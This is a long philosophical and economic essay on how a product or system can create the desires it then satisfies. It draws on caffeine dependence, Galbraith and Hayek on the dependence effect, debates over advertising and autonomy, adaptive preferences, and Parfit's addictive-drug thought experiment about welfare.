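# Preference construction and preference satisfaction: how to tell when a system creates the desire it fulfils

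## What it means for a system to create the desire it fulfils

Preference satisfaction means that a person gets what they prefer. Preference construction means that a person forms a preference through being asked, choosing, using something or being supplied with it, rather than already holding it. Both happen when a product, a market or a piece of software produces a want and then satisfies it. To an observer, this can look exactly like satisfying a want that people already had.

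The first coffee of the morning is an ordinary example. A woman who drinks several cups a day wakes up dull and a little headachy, has a cup, and feels alert within the hour. Her relief is real, but it has two possible explanations. Perhaps people are simply sluggish in the morning, and coffee raises her alertness above its natural morning level. Or perhaps her body has adapted to daily caffeine, a night without it has lowered her alertness below that level, and the cup brings her back up to where a person who never drinks coffee already is. *Faster but not smarter* (Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues, 2013) calls frequent consumers dependent in the limited sense that going without caffeine lowers their alertness, slows their mental performance and gives them headaches. She would wake up dull and be glad of the cup under either explanation, so to tell which is right, one would have to know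 how she would feel this morning had she never taken up coffee, and nobody can observe that directly.

### Preference, desire and need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a preference a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning someone's ranking of one option over another. People's choices and reports are both evidence of their preferences. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind behind those choices or only a summary of their pattern, but an experimenter can record choices and reports without settling that.

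A desire, or want, is a motivation to get or keep something, whether or not the thing is good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, her thoughts keep turning to tea, and she finds her current lack of it unpleasant. If this unpleasantness is part of ordinary desire, then the fact that people miss a product when it's gone does not show that the product created their desire for it.

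A need is something whose lack leaves a person worse off, whether or not they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that young children's eating habits show how far needing and wanting can diverge. It also draws on David Wiggins's distinction between instrumental needs, such as an arsonist's need for a match, and categorical needs, the things human beings must have to avoid harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes that needing a thing means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it counterfactually, in a certain way. If something like that is right, supply can create needs as well as desires, and the coffee drinker may really need her coffee at nine in the morning, though she wouldn't if she had never started drinking it.

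The word "satisfaction" can mislead because it also names a feeling. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case. Someone tricked into believing they won an Olympic medal may feel proud, but their desire to win one remains unsatisfied. People can also get exactly what they wanted and feel little.

It is also possible to like a thing without wanting it, or to want it without liking it. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting is the motivation to seek it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two regions of the brain. The rats never voluntarily ate or drank, yet they showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths. Another study found wanting without liking in cocaine users,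 who could press either of two buttons for an infusion. One day the choice was between saline and a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes this kind of wanting, which cues often trigger in short peaks, from cognitive wanting, which depends on memory and on expectations of what an act will bring. Liking and wanting normally go together, but because they sometimes don't, heavy use is poor evidence of enjoyment, and a rating of enjoyment is a poor measure of how strongly a thing draws people back.

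### Two senses of "constructed"

When psychologists write that people construct their preferences, they usually mean that people form them when asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic thinks that preferences are often like baseball pitches that are neither balls nor strikes until the umpire calls them. He bases this largely on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings of "constructed" that are mixed together in this literature. The first is that a preference changes with context, which the paper argues is true of all preferences. The second is that a person works the preference out while deciding, which happens to a greater or lesser degree depending on goals, cognitive constraints and experience.

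Neither idea covers a lasting change in desire that comes from supply. Someone who prices bets one way and chooses between them another way presumably leaves the laboratory wanting much the same things as before. The coffee drinker, however, wakes up wanting coffee before anyone asks her about it. Evidence that people make up their preferences on the spot doesn't show that companies create people's desires, because a preference that changes with the wording of a question may change back the next day when the wording is different.

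Simonson (2007) challenges the constructive view in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, arguing that people also have inherent preferences, which have most influence when people experience the object, such as by sleeping on the pillow rather than reading its label. If so, using something sometimes reveals a taste the person already had. People cannot easily tell by introspection whether a preference was constructed or already there. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, argue that the feeling of having a preference does not merely reflect how strong or accessible an underlying preference is. Even a sincere claim to have always wanted something is therefore weak evidence that the desire existed beforehand.

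### A counterfactual definition

For lasting changes, a causal definition works best. A system produced a desire to the extent that the desire would have been absent or weaker had the system never operated, so production is a matter of degree. The comparison is with a world where the system never ran, not with the week after someone switches it off, because switching it off leaves in place whatever habits it formed.

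We can't apply the definition until we decide how much counts as "the system". If one video service had never existed, people would probably have spent the same evenings watching a rival. The industry as a whole may therefore have done much to create the desire, even if any single firm did very little.

The answer also depends on how finely one describes the desire. A lonely man may have wanted company all his life, while his wish to open one particular app each night is new. Both descriptions of what he wants are accurate. Philosophers call a desire instrumental if it is for a means to something else, and a realizer desire if it is for something that would count as an instance of what one wants more broadly. The man may open the app as a means to feeling less lonely, or he may regard the conversation as company in itself. In both cases, the broader desire came first.

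Wishes of this sort don't always stay subordinate, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire reports the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's proposal about how new intrinsic desires, desires for a thing for its own sake, arise. An infant whose mother's presence regularly comes before a full stomach and a dry bottom learns, through reward, to want her presence for itself. Someone could perhaps come to want an app for itself in the same way. One rough test would be to offer the man good company by some other means and see whether his wish for the app fades. If it persists at full strength, something new has probably developed in him that the old need for company does not explain.

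### Routes from supply to desire

Supply can lead to desire in several ways, and the definition counts all of them, including some that nobody would complain about.

Discovery is the most innocent way for a system to create a desire it fulfils. One of the economists who wrote *Preference Discovery* had never eaten celeriac and expected not to like it. She tried it and liked it very much. Her desire for celeriac is new, and she has it only because someone supplied the vegetable, but according to the paper she already had the taste. Discovery in this sense means learning about oneself, which the paper separates from learning objective facts about a good. How much people discover depends on how well they can predict what they will like. The economist Tibor Scitovsky thought they predict badly and Gary Becker thought the opposite, though people do seem fairly good at it when the experience is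 familiar and immediate. Unfamiliar products therefore leave the most room for discovery, but with them it is also hardest to rule out that the product formed the taste.

When the wording of an offer or the other items on a menu create a preference on the spot, the effect may be gone by the next day. It matters in the long run mainly when the resulting purchase starts a habit.

In habit formation, past use increases present desire for the same thing without teaching the person anything new about its worth. Physical dependence adds tolerance and withdrawal, so repetition weakens the effect and absence becomes unpleasant. The desire can outlast withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge note that people relapse months or years after stopping a drug, long after the distress has passed. They attribute this to sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's response to a drug and its cues, which increases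 wanting but can leave liking unchanged or lower. Sensitization happens only in susceptible people; they report that 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted. The same supply may therefore create a strong desire in one person and hardly any in another, and a week without distress after stopping doesn't prove that the desire is gone.

A system can also create a desire by changing a person's circumstances rather than the person. Once most people in a town drive, the bus company cuts its routes, and a resident who never cared for cars wants one. She has no craving for a car and her reasons for wanting one are good, but she might still have been better off with the buses. Social expectation works similarly. Many people now count internet access, refrigeration and central heating as needs, though these were once considered mere wants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on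 needs records the suspicion that needs are only desires that society has come to expect people to be able to fulfil.

A system can also create desires through persuasion, above all advertising, the route that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made famous. Persuasion may change a shopper's beliefs. A shopper who comes to think that fluoride prevents cavities will prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may well lose that preference on ceasing to believe it. Persuasion may also change what the shopper values without changing any belief about what the product does. In 1977 Becker and George Stigler argued that economists could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing by stable preferences together with changes in information, prices and income. On that view, most talk of created desires is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences casts doubt on such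 a broad claim, because models in which only beliefs change are subject to fairly strong constraints. But the counterfactual definition applies even if Becker and Stigler are right. The woman's underlying preferences may have stayed constant, but her desire for coffee this morning is still stronger because of the coffee she drank last month.

### Relief, net benefit and created deficit

Suppose one could rate how well off a person is, from 0 to 10, in each of three conditions: never exposed to the product, deprived of it after regular use, and supplied with it. Relief is the gap between supplied and deprived. It divides into two parts:

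relief = net benefit + created deficit

(supplied − deprived) = (supplied − never exposed) + (never exposed − deprived)

The never-exposed score cancels out on the right-hand side, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. It is useful because the same amount of relief can have very different components.

| Case | Never exposed | Deprived | Supplied | Relief | Net benefit | Created deficit |
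|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relief of a created deficit | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All relief of a prior need | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Half and half | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The top row shows the coffee drinker on the less flattering account of her habit: the cup returns her to 6, where she would have been anyway. The middle row might describe a short-sighted man with glasses. Without them he is at 3, as he would be if he had never owned a pair. In the bottom row, the product does some good but also causes part of the discomfort it relieves. The net benefit can also be negative. If the never-exposed score were 7 and the other scores were as in the top row, the person would still feel 3 points of relief but would be a point worse off than if they had never encountered the product.

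An experiment that only takes the product away from its users would find 3 points of relief for both the coffee and the glasses. The two differ in the never-exposed column, but no regular user can supply that score, so researchers have to estimate it from other people. Rogers and colleagues used people who consume little or no caffeine and had taken a placebo as their benchmark for normal alertness. This estimate is only reliable if the groups are otherwise similar, and people who avoid coffee may have differed from coffee drinkers all along.

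The sum is also limited because it measures welfare and not desire, so a product could double how much people want it without changing any of the three scores. It also assumes that all three conditions can be scored on one scale, though philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in material conditions, fulfilled wishes or a state of mind. A created taste can bring a net benefit. A man whose friend drags him to concerts until he loves them may go from 5 to 7. If the concerts stop, he may fall to 4, which is lower than where he started. But people who lose a close friend are also often worse off than before they met, and we don't take that as evidence that the friendship was a trick, so a created deficit need not be a sign of anything sinister.

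### Origin, benefit and endorsement

It helps to ask separately where a desire came from, whether the person is better off than if they had never been exposed to the system, and whether they endorse the desire, meaning that they approve of having it on reflection. Philosophers discuss endorsement in terms of second-order preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke has a desire they don't endorse. A dieter may feel the same way about hunger, even though no company created it.

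Learning where a desire came from can change whether people endorse it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who, to do well at his job, makes himself prefer the useless extras that his brand sells. After he is laid off, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he acquired the preference and chooses not to act on it, and Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. Many coffee drinkers also know that they taught themselves to like coffee, and suspect that the morning cup mostly relieves overnight withdrawal, but they are glad to have the habit.

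## Does it matter where a want came from?

The best-known argument that a want's origin matters is about whole economies rather than individual shoppers. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that producing more goods is as pressing for a rich country as for a poor one. Defenders of that assumption could say that nobody can compare a person's wants at different times, so nobody can prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car. Galbraith conceded this and argued from the origin of the wants instead.

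### Galbraith's argument

1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that production satisfies.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Above all, the process that satisfies the want must not have contrived it.
3. In an affluent society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. So the urgency of those wants can't justify the production.

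Production creates wants passively when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and actively through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith called this the dependence effect. He concluded that economists can't assume welfare is greater at a higher level of production, because it may be the same. He didn't conclude that richer societies are worse off.

To make the second step plausible, Galbraith imagined a man assailed every morning by demons that fill him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring the demons on, there is every reason to applaud the effort to find him the goods. But if he cultivated them himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up further, he might wonder whether to keep looking for more goods or try to reduce the number of demons.

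A strange origin doesn't disqualify a want. Galbraith accepted that wants can have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and that a society may still have an admirable case for satisfying them. He objected only when the process of satisfying wants also creates them.

He also compared economists to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. This example counts against his second step, because the injured pedestrians need beds urgently even though the doctor caused their need. But the doctor can't cite the full wards as proof of how much good he does. The argument's conclusion could therefore mean that a created want matters less to the person who has it, which is false of the pedestrians and probably of a smoker in withdrawal. Or it could mean that a supplier earns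 less credit for meeting a want when there would have been less to meet without the supplier. The second reading is much more defensible, and it doesn't depend on the second step.

Galbraith had another reason for thinking that created wants aren't urgent. A hungry man never needs to be told that he needs food, so if advertising can produce a want, Galbraith inferred, the want can't be very pressing. But a man with undiagnosed diabetes does need to be told about insulin. People who can be persuaded to want something didn't already feel the want, but they may have needed the thing all along.

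His evidence that production creates wants was largely the size of advertising budgets, about $110 billion in 1987 according to a later edition. But firms would spend heavily even if advertising only moved customers between brands, because any firm that stopped would lose customers to the others. Economists have reached conflicting conclusions about whether advertising raises total consumption or merely follows it.

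### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people wouldn't want most things if nobody produced them, but denied that anything follows about how important those wants are. He thought that the only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. If a desire is unimportant because it isn't innate, he argued, then "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important."

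Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody had an independent desire for novels before there were any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow didn't originate with him. Schools try to instil such tastes in children and even employ producers of literature to do it. By Galbraith's reasoning, people's desire to read literature could not justify producing it.

Hayek also objected that Galbraith, by calling wants the "fruits" of production, implied that producers determine what people want without stating it outright. Hayek agreed that every producer tries to do this. But he argued that each one's success depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences, and that the uncoordinated efforts of all producers are only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes. Even if each consumer faced pressure from a single producer, he expected the example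 of other people to offset the harm soon.

He had a separate answer about status. Some people in Europe used to go short of food to dress respectably. Perhaps that was misguided, he wrote, but it hardly proved that they had more income than they knew how to use wisely. His larger worry was political, since he took the dependence effect to be the latest excuse for letting governments decide how people's incomes are spent.

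The literature example is a serious problem for Galbraith. One defence is that he never cared whether wants come from inside or outside the person, because he thought all wants were social, and that his real subject was how urgent they are. That may well be the right reading of the book. But then his argument doesn't depend on where a want came from, and he could simply have said that a second car is less urgent than a house.

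But literature and the demons differ in a way Hayek didn't discuss. Someone who learns to love Trollope presumably gets a net benefit, while the man with the demons only gets relief from a deficit the demons created. Satisfying the want helps produce more of it in both cases, so the problem with the demons must be the missing net benefit.

### If one supplier controls the want

Hayek conceded in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because in ordinary markets producers compete and consumers can see what their neighbours buy. The concession matters more now, because a supplier that chooses what each person sees, measures the response and adjusts is in a different position from those producers, especially if its users can't see what it shows to anyone else.

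Even if we narrow Galbraith's claim to wants that one supplier controls and profits from, it doesn't follow that these wants are unimportant, as the injured pedestrians show. But the narrower claim does hold as a point about evidence. A sale is normally some evidence that a product does the buyer good, because the buyer could have kept the money. The more the seller did to produce the desire, the weaker this evidence is, because the sale increasingly reflects the seller's skill at producing desires. The profit motive makes this worse, since the seller gains from the desire whether or not the buyer does. By contrast, a teacher who gives her pupils a taste for poetry usually earns nothing extra when they buy a book.

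Firms may have much less control than this. In Econlib's short biography of Galbraith, the economist David Henderson uses General Motors as evidence against him. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that the company's designs didn't reflect the current fashion in cars but were the fashion. General Motors had about half the American market at the time, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half. This is good evidence that even a huge firm couldn't keep people wanting its own cars, but it is hardly evidence about whether the industry made people want cars, because the customers General Motors lost presumably bought cars from other companies.

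Dutt (2008), in *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, defends Galbraith's analysis against three objections: that firms can't create wants without consumers' consent, that people may gain from consuming more even if firms did create their wants, and that higher consumption benefits people by raising demand across the economy. Dutt relies on research about income and happiness and on a simple model of growth and distribution. The happiness research alone can't establish that sellers create wants, however. Extra consumption may bring little extra happiness because sellers create wants as fast as they satisfy them, or because people get used to what they have.

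The economist Alexandre Chirat argues that online behavioural advertising, which chooses the adverts people see based on their online activity, strengthens the dependence effect. Munier and Wang (2006), in *Consumer Sovereign and Consumption Routine*, take a middle position, arguing that producers and consumers share power because both have limited knowledge.

### Wants that a person endorses

Philosophers have mostly started from the person rather than the economy, and have tried to say when a want counts as someone's own. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", where he describes endorsement in terms of second-order desires. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but, as the political theorist Christian Rostbøll explains, doesn't want to want it. A willing addict is just as dependent but is delighted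 about it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would crave it whatever he thought about the craving.

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, used this idea to defend advertising. He imagines seeing a television advert for Grecian Formula 16, a hair product, and suddenly wanting to be young again. Following Hayek, he thinks that the advert can produce this desire and the desire can still be truly his. He hadn't always liked Satie's music either, but the desire to hear it was his own from the moment it first hit him. In his view, a desire is his unless he disowns it, as a kleptomaniac may disown the urge to steal. He does disown his desire for A-1 Steak Sauce, which he blames on a repetitive advert, but he thinks that such cases are exceptional. His best evidence is that he often buys the same product again "without regret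 or remorse".

Arrington is less fair to the philosopher David Braybrooke, who had argued that consumers with better information and more options might want something quite different. Arrington calls this empty, because we would want different things if the world were different. Nobody would want shelter in a tropical paradise, for example. But a counterfactual can be informative if it changes only one thing. If a man would lose interest in a hair dye after reading a plain list of what it does, we learn something about the adverts.

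Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason, and so removes the possibility of decision. He used the term to mean subliminal messages, endless repetition, and adverts that link a product with unconscious desires for things like power and sex.

Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about control. Arrington held that one person controls another only if the first intends the second to act in a certain way, that intention causes the act, and the first intends to ensure that all the conditions necessary for the act are met. Advertisers don't usually meet the last requirement, because they rely on desires for youth or adventure that the buyer already has. Crisp replied by imagining an evil genius who puts electrodes in Crisp's brain and makes him dance a jig by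 linking dancing to his unconscious desire for power. The genius also relies on a desire that Crisp already had, yet clearly controls him. Crisp is surely right, so a supplier can exploit an existing desire and still control what a person does about it.

Crisp's argument about endorsement is weaker. In his view, many people have a powerful second-order desire that nobody should secretly shape what they want without a good reason, so they would disown any desire that they knew came purely from persuasive advertising. He dismisses repeat purchases as evidence of endorsement because they might only show how well the advertising worked. That seems correct, since heavy smokers are repeat customers too. But he also suggests that if some people claim to have no such second-order desire, the lack of it is itself evidence of profound manipulation. It's then hard to see what a contented customer could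 do or say that would count against his argument.

Sales data could in principle settle another disagreement between Arrington and Crisp. The economist Philip Nelson had argued that heavy advertising is useful information in itself, because it wouldn't pay to keep advertising a bad product. Arrington likewise expects people to stop buying a product that doesn't give them the advertised feeling. Crisp expects them to keep buying it for as long as the advertising continues, because they never bought it on its merits.

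Neither author had much evidence about how the adverts work. Both cite a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold far more ice cream after it flashed adverts on the screen too briefly for viewers to notice. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that nobody has replicated the result and that later researchers called the original study a hoax.

Even good evidence that a person endorses a desire would face a standard counterexample, in which someone else manufactured both the desire and the endorsement. A cult may make a recruit want to serve its leader and also make him glad that he wants to. Second-order desires have causes too, and if we require a third-order desire to back up the second, there is no obvious place to stop. Aylsworth describes how Richard Lippke applied this worry to advertising as a whole. Lippke thought that advertising encourages people to accept the consumer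 lifestyle uncritically. If it does, we shouldn't be surprised when they approve of the particular desires that go with it. A recommender system might similarly shift what its users want and what they want to want.

This worry is hard to limit to particular cases. Anne Cunningham objected that a similar argument by Andrew Sneddon implies that accepting almost any ideology, such as Catholicism, is enough to undermine a person's autonomy. Aylsworth thinks she overstates the problem, because what matters is whether the person came to the ideology autonomously. But to find that out, we have to ask how people came to approve of what they approve of now.

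### Wants with an acceptable history

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, makes history part of the definition. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which come to roughly this. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they attended to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
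- this lack of resistance doesn't depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- their reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The cult recruit fails these conditions if his indoctrination stopped him from reflecting. The conditions also leave room for manipulation that people would welcome. Christman says that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. In Aylsworth's example, Samantha has tried everything to give up smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who gets her to stop by exploiting an unconscious fear. On Christman's account, Samantha may be fully autonomous because she would accept what the hypnotist did, whereas anyone who objected to all manipulation would have to condemn it.

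Aylsworth also imagines two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites play on her unconscious fears, and she buys products she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his site he would like to read more diverse viewpoints but sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site shows him adverts subtly suggesting that wider reading will give him sex appeal, and the adverts work. Maya would reject the process if she knew about it, while Ricardo might not. Aylsworth still thinks the vast majority of manipulative advertising is wrong, because most consumers wouldn't accept someone else's profit as a good reason for altering what they want.

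The historical account also has counterexamples. Suppose a girl's parents force her to learn the piano, and she fights them for years but loves to play at thirty. She resisted the process that gave her the desire, so on a natural reading of the first condition the desire isn't fully hers, which is hard to believe. Another counterexample is a man who cheerfully started smoking, knowing the risks, and now can't stop. The way he acquired the desire is unobjectionable, and the problem is his present inability to stop. Mele observes that Christman's rationality condition covers only reflection on how a desire developed, and reports that Christman, in correspondence, wished to require present rationality as well.

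Manufactured endorsement is a problem here too. Christman points out that an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated, and that fierce enough conditioning could make people identify with their desires even after they learn where the desires came from. His second condition is meant to deal with such people, but to apply it we must already know which influences inhibit reflection. A strict religious upbringing and a university education both make some thoughts come more easily than others, and people disagree about which of the two does more to inhibit reflection.

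### Desires that shrink to fit the supply

So far the worry has been that supply makes desires grow, but desires can also shrink to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences and modelled them on the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A person with adaptive preferences may get everything they want, and so may the customer of a firm that creates a desire and then satisfies it. A measure of preference satisfaction would count both as successes.

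Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to be content with what they can have. An adaptive preference forms without the person noticing and relieves the tension of wanting something unattainable, as when the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster also distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences formed by learning. If someone who has lived in both town and country prefers the country, that preference should survive a move back to town. A preference that depends only on the available options should reverse when the options change.

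He also suggested checking whether I'm free both to do what I want and not to do it. If I am, necessity can't have shaped my want. This check works well enough for sour grapes, but it doesn't help with advertising, since a shopper facing forty breakfast cereals is free to take any of them or none, and a campaign may still have shaped her choice.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences are a poor guide to whether a society treats people justly. She would rather judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, including whether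 they can live in good health.

Serene Khader agrees that we need some standard of human flourishing, but in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) she objects to treating people in such situations as lacking autonomy. A woman who lets her husband eat first, knowing what will happen if she doesn't, may be making a shrewd bargain when she has very few options. Khader therefore defines worrying preferences as those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change under better conditions and some critical scrutiny. If she is right, whether a want is the person's own and whether it is good for them are separate questions, even in the cases that look worst.

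### What evidence each criterion needs

To apply Galbraith's argument to a real product, researchers would have to make the counterfactual comparison for the whole product category, not just one firm. To test Hayek's objection, they would need an experiment on whether a supplier can control people's wants. The supplier would randomly vary what it does to different people, and researchers would check whether it can move their wants in whatever direction it chooses and whether the effect lasts when competitors and friends also influence them.

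To find out whether people endorse a desire, researchers can ask whether they would keep it if they could drop it without effort or loss. The question has to be about the desire rather than the product. Behaviour is also evidence. For example, people who pay for a tool that limits their use of a product may not endorse their desire to use it. Surveying only long-standing users isn't enough, since the product may have produced their approval along with their habit. A better study would ask people before they start using the product, then compare them later with people randomly assigned not to use it. Even then, a rise in approval among users could mean that they discovered the product is good or that it shaped their standards.

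One way to apply the historical criterion is to tell people truthfully how they came to have a desire and see whether they disown it. Researchers would first have to establish that history, which takes much the same causal evidence that Galbraith needed. They would also have to record approval and consumption separately, because continued buying wouldn't show that people accept how they came to want something. Crisp predicted that the cinema audience, on learning the truth, would have kept craving ice cream but no longer accepted the craving.

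The obvious way to test whether a preference is adaptive, or shaped by scarcity, is to give people more options and enough time to learn what the new ones are like. If they keep the old preference, it probably wasn't adaptive. If they change their minds, the old preference may have been adaptive, or the new surroundings may have created a new desire. The change alone doesn't show which preference serves them better.

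## Is anyone better off when a desire is created and then satisfied?

To say which preference serves a person better, we need some idea of what makes a life go well. If satisfying a craving is worth nothing in itself, then a cup of coffee that only brings a coffee drinker back to the alertness she would have had anyway seems to have done nothing for her on balance. But according to the desire-satisfaction theory, one of the main theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If that's right, a woman who acquires a new desire and satisfies it every day may have gained something, even if she feels no better than before.

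### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a version of the desire-fulfilment theory that he called Summative. It gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each unmet desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. The theory needs some limit on which desires count. If a man wants a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger later does so without the man hearing of it, the man's life hasn't improved. Parfit therefore preferred a version that counts only desires about one's own life.

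Parfit then imagined telling someone who believes the additive theory that he is about to make their life go better by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if they go an hour without the drug. Parfit will give them ample supplies, so this won't happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the person will otherwise live as they do now.

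Most people would turn this down, and would regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead anyway. But their objection might be fairly mild, perhaps a dislike of being addicted to anything and the nuisance of always carrying supplies. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 2. (The numbers are invented.) Even if we count the unmet wish again every day, the total for a year is:

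(365 × 8) − (365 × 2) = 2,920 − 730 = +2,190

So the additive theory counts the injection as a large benefit, and would count it as a larger one if people craved the drug twice as much. Parfit thought this implausible, and he seems right, since the person has gained only a craving and a supply of what they crave.

The example also shows that the welfare scores used earlier to separate net benefit from created deficit depend on a theory of welfare. Someone who scores people by how they feel would give Parfit's addict the same score as a person who never had the drug, and would conclude that all the relief comes from a created deficit. An additive theorist who agreed on every fact about the drug would still score the addict higher and conclude that the drug did some good.

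Parfit rejected the obvious repair, which is to ignore desires that the person would rather not have, because it would imply that agony can't be bad for anyone. In his view, an experience is painful because the person having it wants it to stop. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop, but would much prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state wouldn't hurt. A theory that ignored unwanted desires would ignore this one too. So endorsement may help to decide whether a desire is a person's own, but we can't assess their welfare by simply ignoring the desires they don't endorse.

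Parfit's own solution was to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The person would rather not become addicted, and afterwards would rather stop. They took the morning cravings into account in forming these preferences, so the theory doesn't count the cravings separately and implies that the injection makes them worse off. Parfit thought there were countless real cases like this, in which one of two possible lives contains more satisfied desires but the person would prefer the other whichever they led.

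Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that anyone can define "global" so that it gives this result. The addict can consider each injection as a whole part of life, so the desire for it seems to count as global. Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher was a major desire, but it wasn't about his whole life.

Another difficulty is that Parfit's addict never comes to approve of the addiction. Suppose the drug also made people strongly glad to be addicted, even though they would have refused it beforehand. Parfit discussed a similar conflict, in which he would be glad of his evening whether he stayed at home with *King Lear* or went to a party. He thought the better evening was the one he would be more strongly glad to have chosen. By that rule, a drug that made people glad enough to be addicted would count as a benefit even on the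 global theory.

Parfit also argued against adding by comparing fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On the additive theory the long life eventually comes out ahead, a conclusion Parfit rejected. Heathwood thinks the long life may be better. Nearly everyone would prefer a hundred years, each 95 per cent as good, to the original fifty. We can then keep doubling the length, with the same percentage loss of quality each time. After ninety steps each year is only about 1 per cent as good as at the start, but if every step was an improvement, the last life is better than the first. This is a respectable defence of adding small goods, but it doesn't help with the drug, where it's doubtful that there is any extra good to add.

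### Desires that last and desires that vanish on delivery

Before answering Parfit, Heathwood defended the additive theory against other objections in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). The paper counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, which excludes many desires for products. The lonely man opens an app each night purely as a means to company, so he benefits when he gets company, not when he opens the app.

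Heathwood also requires that the person still have the desire when it is satisfied. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when they no longer care, gains nothing. His example of an artificially aroused desire is wanting a Flowbee, a haircutting gadget that works with a vacuum, after a late night of infomercials. He thinks a desire produced by clever marketing alone will probably disappear soon after the parcel arrives, so the theory doesn't have to say that the purchase did him good. But if he is glad to get the Flowbee and stays glad, he is better off, and an objectionable origin doesn't by itself make a desire defective. He might still be worse off overall if he broke his budget to buy it. He can make sense of the complaint that such desires are inauthentic only as a claim that they conflict with many of the person's other desires, and the additive theory already takes such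 conflicts into account.

Heathwood gives no data for his prediction that marketed desires tend to vanish once consumers get the product. It is more plausible for gadgets than for things people buy every day. A company that depends on repeat customers has good reason to create desires that outlast the purchase, and his theory implies nothing wrong with those desires as long as the supply lasts. Heathwood observes that someone who will never be able to afford symphony tickets is probably better off with a taste for Muzak. It seems to follow that a supplier can make almost any desire worth having by guaranteeing to satisfy it, as in Parfit's drug example, which Heathwood sets aside in a footnote.

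Heathwood returned to Parfit's addiction case in the later guide to Parfit's appendix, where he doubts that the case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection and knowingly goes on wanting it while it happens, yet supposedly gets no pleasure. By Parfit's own account, an experience that someone wants while having it is a pleasant one. If the injections are pleasant, then Parfit has done roughly what a friend does by introducing you to a harmless food that you come to love and can always get. Heathwood's examples include morning coffee. He adds that psychologists define addiction by distress or harm, both of which Parfit has removed, so the word "addictive" biases our judgement. The addict still wishes to be free of the drug, but Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. He thinks it would be best to lose the aversion,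 but that someone who can't should enjoy the pleasure and put up with the aversion.

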